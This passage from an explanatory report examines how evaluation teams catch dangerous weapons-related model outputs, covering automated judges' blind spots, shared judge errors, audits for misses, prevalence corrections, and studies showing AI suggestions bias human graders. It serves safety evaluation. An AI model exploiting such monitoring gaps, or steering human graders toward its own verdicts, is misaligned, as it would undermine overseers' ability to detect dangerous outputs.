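| Two graders read what the judge flags | 590 | 415 | 8 | 4 |
| Two graders read what two judges disagree about | 950 | 665 | 1 | 32 |

Having two people check the judge's flags takes an eighth of the time one person would need to read everything, and it produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms. The advantage on misses disappears if the judge misses more than about 7% of dangerous outputs. FAR.AI's judge missed 24%, which would leave about 26 dangerous outputs undetected in this batch. A team with a judge like that should have people read much more, at least in the subjects where the judge is weakest.

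Having people settle disagreements between two judges looks excellent in the table, but only because the calculation assumes that the judges make unrelated mistakes. Real judges often share mistakes, so they disagree less often. People then have less to read, and more dangerous outputs get through because both judges passed them. The team would notice the saved hours but not the extra misses. Also, no one would check the 115 outputs that both judges flagged, about 25 of which are safe.

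A team with only one judge can run it several times on each output and send people the outputs where its verdicts vary. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 factual sentences written by Gemini. The judge checked each sentence 50 times, and people decided the 280 sentences on which no more than 62% of its usable answers agreed. On those sentences, the majority vote of the human raters was right 71.3% of the time and the judge 60.5%. Accuracy on the full set rose from 87.7% with the judge alone to 89.3%.

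Based on the published percentages, the judge made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them on sentences where it was confident. No person saw those sentences under this design. Sending uncertain cases to people is a good use of their time, but it can't replace checking the confident verdicts.

A random audit provides that check. One grader could read 500 random outputs from the batch in about 167 hours. This would find only about 5 of the 100 dangerous outputs, so the audit is useful for measuring the judge's performance rather than for finding everything dangerous. People can also grade with a model's help, which changes how they read the outputs but not which outputs they read. This approach has its own problems, discussed below.

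### Looking for the judge's misses

If people read only the outputs the judge flags, nobody learns what it missed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* accepts this limitation because nearly all the answers the judge passed were safe, and labelling them would have used up the budget.

A random audit is a poor way to find these misses. Reading 300 passed outputs gives only the 15% chance, calculated earlier, of including at least one miss. For a 95% chance, a grader would have to read about 4,240 outputs, which would take 1,400 hours.

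A targeted audit starts where misses are most likely. If 3 of the 5 misses were among the 470 passed outputs with the highest danger scores, one grader could read all 470 in about 157 hours and would probably find two or three of those misses. Whether misses cluster just below the threshold depends on the judge, and the team can check by running known-dangerous items through it and looking at the scores of those it passes. If many get very low scores, the audit should use other signals, such as the hazard of the request, the amount of technical detail, or a confirmed dangerous answer to the same request.

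A second judge can also search the 9,410 passed outputs. If it is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent of the first judge's, it will flag nearly all 5 misses, along with about 470 safe outputs. But the *Coin Flip* audit found that judges tend to share mistakes. If the second judge caught only 30% of the first one's misses, it would find one or two of the 5, and people would still have to read about 470 false alarms.

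The second judge should therefore come from a different model family and use a different method. For example, one judge could score the whole answer while the other checks it against a list of necessary steps. The team should choose the second judge by how well it does on dangerous items that the first one passed, even if another candidate has better overall accuracy.

A team can also estimate how often a model would produce a dangerous answer by sampling in a way that makes such answers more common, then correcting for the oversampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) matched the results of ordinary sampling this way with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs. An automated judge decided which outputs were harmful, so its mistakes carry over into the estimate. For weapons topics, the method would also deliberately create more dangerous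 text.

### Correcting the judge's count

A team comparing two models or two safeguards needs to know what share of outputs are dangerous. The judge's raw figure for this batch is 5.9%, almost six times the true 1%.

The Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests, uses the judge's known error rates. Let *S* be the share of dangerous outputs that the judge flags and *C* the share of safe outputs that it passes. If a share *θ* of the batch is dangerous, the judge will flag a share

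$$p = S\theta + (1-C)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for *θ* gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + C - 1}{S + C - 1} = \frac{0.059 + 0.95 - 1}{0.95 + 0.95 - 1} = 0.01$$

So if the judge flags 5.9% of outputs, the estimated share that is dangerous is 1.0%. This estimate is very sensitive to *C*, the share of safe outputs that the judge passes. If the team assumed that *C* was 96% instead of 95%, the estimate would be 2.1%. At 94%, it would be slightly below zero, which is impossible. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains that this happens whenever the flagged share is lower than the assumed false-alarm rate.

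The correction also can't fix the results of a judge that finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught roughly a fifth of the defect patterns in a set of customer-service conversations and, in one test, flagged none. A count of zero from such a judge gives almost no information about how many defects there are.

Prediction-powered inference starts from a sample that both people and the judge have graded. It takes the judge's average on the whole batch and adds the average gap between the human and judge verdicts in the sample:

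$$\hat\theta = \text{judge's average on the batch} + \text{average of (human} - \text{judge) in the sample}$$

Suppose people grade 500 random outputs. On average they will find 1.0% dangerous, while the judge flags 5.9% of the same outputs. The gap is −4.9 points, so the estimate is 5.9 − 4.9 = 1.0%.

With 500 human grades, the 95% margin of error on this estimate is about 1.9 percentage points. If the team used only the human grades, the margin would be 0.9 points. The correction makes the estimate less precise because the judge is wrong about 5% of outputs while only 1% are dangerous. The sample should contain about 25 of the judge's false alarms, but it could easily contain 20 or 30, and each difference of five moves the estimate by one point.

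The Rogan–Gladen margin is slightly larger, at about 2.1 points if the team estimates the judge's error rates from the same 500 outputs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out when this correction beats human grades alone. By their formula, a judge that is 95% accurate on both dangerous and safe outputs helps only if between about 6% and 94% of the batch is dangerous. If only 1% were dangerous, the judge would need to be about 99% accurate. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to help, although one judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

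### Choosing between the corrections

When people grade a random sample of the batch, prediction-powered inference is the better choice. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that in large samples its margin of error is never wider than Rogan–Gladen's. The difference can be large with weak judges. When they estimated how often people preferred one model to another, Rogan–Gladen's intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, so they gave almost no information. A tuned version of prediction-powered inference gave intervals of 27 to 30 points.

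Lee and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen, unlike prediction-powered inference, still works when the graded sample has a different base rate from the batch. Suppose a team reuses a set of known-answer items, half of them dangerous. The judge's misses and false alarms cancel out on that set, so the average gap is zero. Prediction-powered inference would leave the 5.9% unchanged, while Rogan–Gladen would still give 1.0%.

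That advantage depends on the judge making errors at the same rates on both sets. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction in a study of scientific peer review and calls the same assumption plausible but untested for one of its comparisons. The assumption is often doubtful in weapons grading, because judges do worse on some models and subjects than on others. Grading a fresh random sample from the current batch takes more human time but doesn't need the assumption.

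### Getting more from 500 grades

The tuned version gives the judge less weight:

$$\hat\theta = \bar h + \lambda\,(\bar j_{\text{batch}} - \bar j_{\text{sample}})$$

Here *h̄* is the share of the sample that people found dangerous, and the two *j̄* terms are the shares that the judge flagged in the batch and in the sample. A weight *λ* of 1 gives the plain method, and a weight of 0 uses the human grades alone. In this example the best weight is about 0.16, because about 16% of flagged outputs are dangerous and almost none of the passed ones are. With that weight, the margin falls to 0.8 points, slightly smaller than without the judge.

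Stratified sampling achieves the same thing more simply. The team divides the batch by the judge's verdict or score, samples from each part, and weights the human results by the size of each part. If the team splits the 500 grades in proportion to size, about 30 go to flagged outputs and 470 to passed ones, and the margin is again 0.8 points. Splitting the grades equally reduces the margin to about 0.4 points.

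| How the team uses 500 human grades | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.1 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 1.9 |
| Human grades alone | 0.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | 0.8 |
| Stratified, in proportion | 0.8 |
| Stratified, half flagged and half passed | 0.4 |

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, recommend proportional stratified sampling as a starting point. They tested it on human preferences and on whether cited sources supported a model's answers. With ten score bands, the best correction of the kind they tried reduced the remaining squared error by only 1% to 5% in their main comparisons. Unequal sampling sometimes helped more, but it made the estimates worse when the judge gave confident scores to outputs that people disagreed about. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in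 *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, combine stratification with correction by giving the judge a separate weight in each part of the batch, which is useful when the judge is reliable on some kinds of question and not on others.

The 0.4 in the table is too optimistic for rare dangers. A sample of 250 passed outputs has only about a 12% chance of including any of the 5 misses. If it includes none, the estimated number of misses is zero, although the true number could be over 100. If it includes one, that output counts as about 38 and raises the estimate by 0.4 points. Symmetrical margins are also misleading for the human grades, since finding 5 dangerous outputs in 500 is consistent with a true share from 0.3% to 2.3%.

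A team that already has people grade every flagged output doesn't need to estimate the dangerous share of those outputs, so it can use all 500 extra grades on passed outputs and get a better estimate for the batch. If people find 95 dangerous outputs among the flagged ones and none among the 500 passed ones, the batch probably contains between 95 and about 150 dangerous outputs, or roughly 1.0% to 1.5%, assuming the human grades are correct. The grading takes about 580 hours in total.

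### When machine advice makes people worse

Some of the best evidence on how people use machine advice comes from breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and saw a suggested rating for each, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

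| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time after a bad suggestion. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study with nine readers and 20 brain-scan cases, found that false AI marks strongly influenced inexperienced readers but did not affect very experienced ones. Each experience group had only three people, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune.

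People can also read the evidence correctly and still follow bad advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists who had put a scan in the right category switched to the AI's wrong recommendation for treatment or follow-up in 19.4% of cases. A weapons grader could likewise score every checklist item correctly and then accept the judge's wrong overall verdict. Calculating the overall score from the item scores, as Li and colleagues' formula does, reduces this risk.

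Screening programmes have nevertheless had good results with AI. In Sweden's MASAI trial, software sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and showed the radiologists its findings. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that this method detected 29% more cancers with 44% less reading and no significant rise in false positives. In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists did not see the AI's results. One radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*.

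These results are consistent with Dratsch's, because advice that is wrong 30% of the time does much more damage than more reliable advice. Screening programmes can also discover their misses, because a missed cancer often shows up before the next scan. If a weapons judge's verdicts start to mislead graders, nothing comparable will reveal the errors, so the case for hiding those verdicts is stronger than in medicine.

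A model's suggestions can sway human labelers and so inflate the model's measured accuracy. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowd workers label quotations by theme, some with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions saved no time, but workers felt more confident with them. Of the labels that a majority of workers chose, 40% matched GPT-4's when workers saw no suggestions, and 81% to 87% did when they saw GPT-4's suggestions. When the researchers used the assisted labels as the correct answers, GPT-4's accuracy score rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its own labels had not changed.

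So an evaluation team can't use grades made with a judge's help to validate that judge. These grades also overstate how much graders agree. All five people agreed on 8% of the labels without help and on 38% when the interface highlighted the model's choices in advance. The themes were open to interpretation and the workers weren't specialists, so experts checking a quantity in a protocol may be harder to sway.

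### What kind of help to give

Jain and colleagues tested nine ways of helping people rate the sentences their judge was unsure about. The only one that significantly improved accuracy was showing people the judge's search results and selected quotations without its reasoning or verdict. This raised people's accuracy from 71% to 79% when the judge was right and left it about the same when the judge was wrong. Adding the judge's reasoning and verdicts produced the highest accuracy when the judge was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong.

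The whole system's accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3% when raters had the quotations to help them and several people's verdicts were combined. After the raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the judge's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them less accurate than they were when working alone.

The judge's help is therefore most likely to make human grading worse when it gives a verdict with reasons, when the graders have become better than the judge, and when the team sends people only the outputs the judge grades poorly. Expert weapons graders who settle uncertain cases may meet all three conditions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, makes the related point that a persuasive explanation can lead people to defer every time, which removes the benefit of involving them.

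It is safer to have the grader record a verdict first, then show them sources without any conclusion and log every change to the verdict. Having a model find the sources could save a lot of time, since fact-checking takes up so much of the work. But a model that gathers the best literature on each step of a weapons protocol also creates a hazardous document. The team should limit the model to checking particular claims and store the results as carefully as the outputs being graded.

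### How many graders

Grading the 590 flagged outputs twice and settling the disagreements takes about 1,240 readings, including about 207 of dangerous outputs. Adding graders reduces how much each person reads, but each grader also needs testing, which exposes them to 59 known-dangerous items, a test that can rule out a miss rate above 5%. The last column below uses an invented one-in-a-thousand chance that any one grader leaks or misuses the material.

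| Graders | Dangerous outputs each, from the batch | Dangerous outputs each, with test items | Total hours of testing | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52 | 111 | 79 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 21 | 80 | 197 | 1.0% |
| 20 | 10 | 69 | 393 | 2.0% |

Using 20 graders instead of 4 cuts each person's exposure from the batch by four-fifths, but cuts their total exposure, including exposure from testing, by only about two-fifths. Testing 20 people takes as long as having two graders read the flagged pile. The chance of a leak also rises fivefold.

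Differences in how strictly people grade further complicate the choice of panel size. On a large panel, whether an output counts as dangerous depends more on which two people read it, and the team has fewer grades from each person to estimate how strict they are. On a small panel, one unusually lenient grader affects a large share of the verdicts. Adding graders makes the batch average more stable, but it doesn't make individual verdicts more consistent unless everyone also grades some of the same items.

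A small standing panel seems better than a large temporary one. If its members take the test once a year and grade several batches, the test items add much less exposure per batch. But a release can't always wait for a small panel, and if only three or four people in the world know a subject well enough, there may be no reserve graders.

### Watching what people can do

A team can avoid some of these problems by observing what people achieve instead of judging text. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave everyone internet access and gave a randomly chosen half leading AI models as well. The participants spent eight weeks in a laboratory attempting five harmless tasks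 that together resembled the steps for making a virus.

Instruments measured most of the results, such as whether cells were alive or a DNA sequence was correct, and nobody had to decide whether a written plan looked feasible. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed the groups together, so the staff who ran the tests didn't know whose work they were testing.

The models made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of 22 steps. An analysis the researchers added afterwards estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a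 plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Experts also misjudged how people in the trial would perform. Specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of people without AI and 27% of people with it would complete the core tasks. Both figures were much too high. The researchers had also expected beginners to find growing cells hard, but more than half managed it. Graders who estimate feasibility from text could easily make the same mistakes.

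Observing results takes much more work than grading outputs, though. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or about 22,600 hours in total, which is more than 50 times the 415 hours needed to grade the flagged outputs. The study also needed a fully equipped laboratory, ethics approval, safety training and an advisory board. It was still too small, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

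A trial like this is also too slow to decide each model release. The sessions ended in August 2025 and the paper came out the following February, while Anthropic alone released several frontier models in 2026. Such a trial can't fully replace judgement either, because someone has to choose the tasks and define success. Hong and colleagues relaxed one criterion on the second day, and lowered another fivefold after the sessions had ended but before they knew which participants had used AI. The tasks left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so success would not have shown that someone could do the whole job alone.

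Some studies save money by using only computer tasks. Scale Labs and its partners gave non-experts up to 13 hours for biology problems such as troubleshooting virology experiments. People with AI beat those with only internet search on nearly all the tasks, and beat experts on several. But the best model working alone often beat the people using it, so such a study may partly measure how well people pass on a model's answers. The contrast with the laboratory trial suggests that success on computer tasks is weak evidence that someone could do the laboratory work, although the two studies used different tasks and possibly different models.

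Laboratory trials may be most valuable for testing graders. Participants' chat logs contain the instructions that models gave them, and the laboratory records show what happened next. Graders could score those instructions for correctness and usability without knowing the outcomes, and a team could then compare the scores with the real results. The material would be harmless, and the results would be something close to an answer key, which weapons grading lacks.
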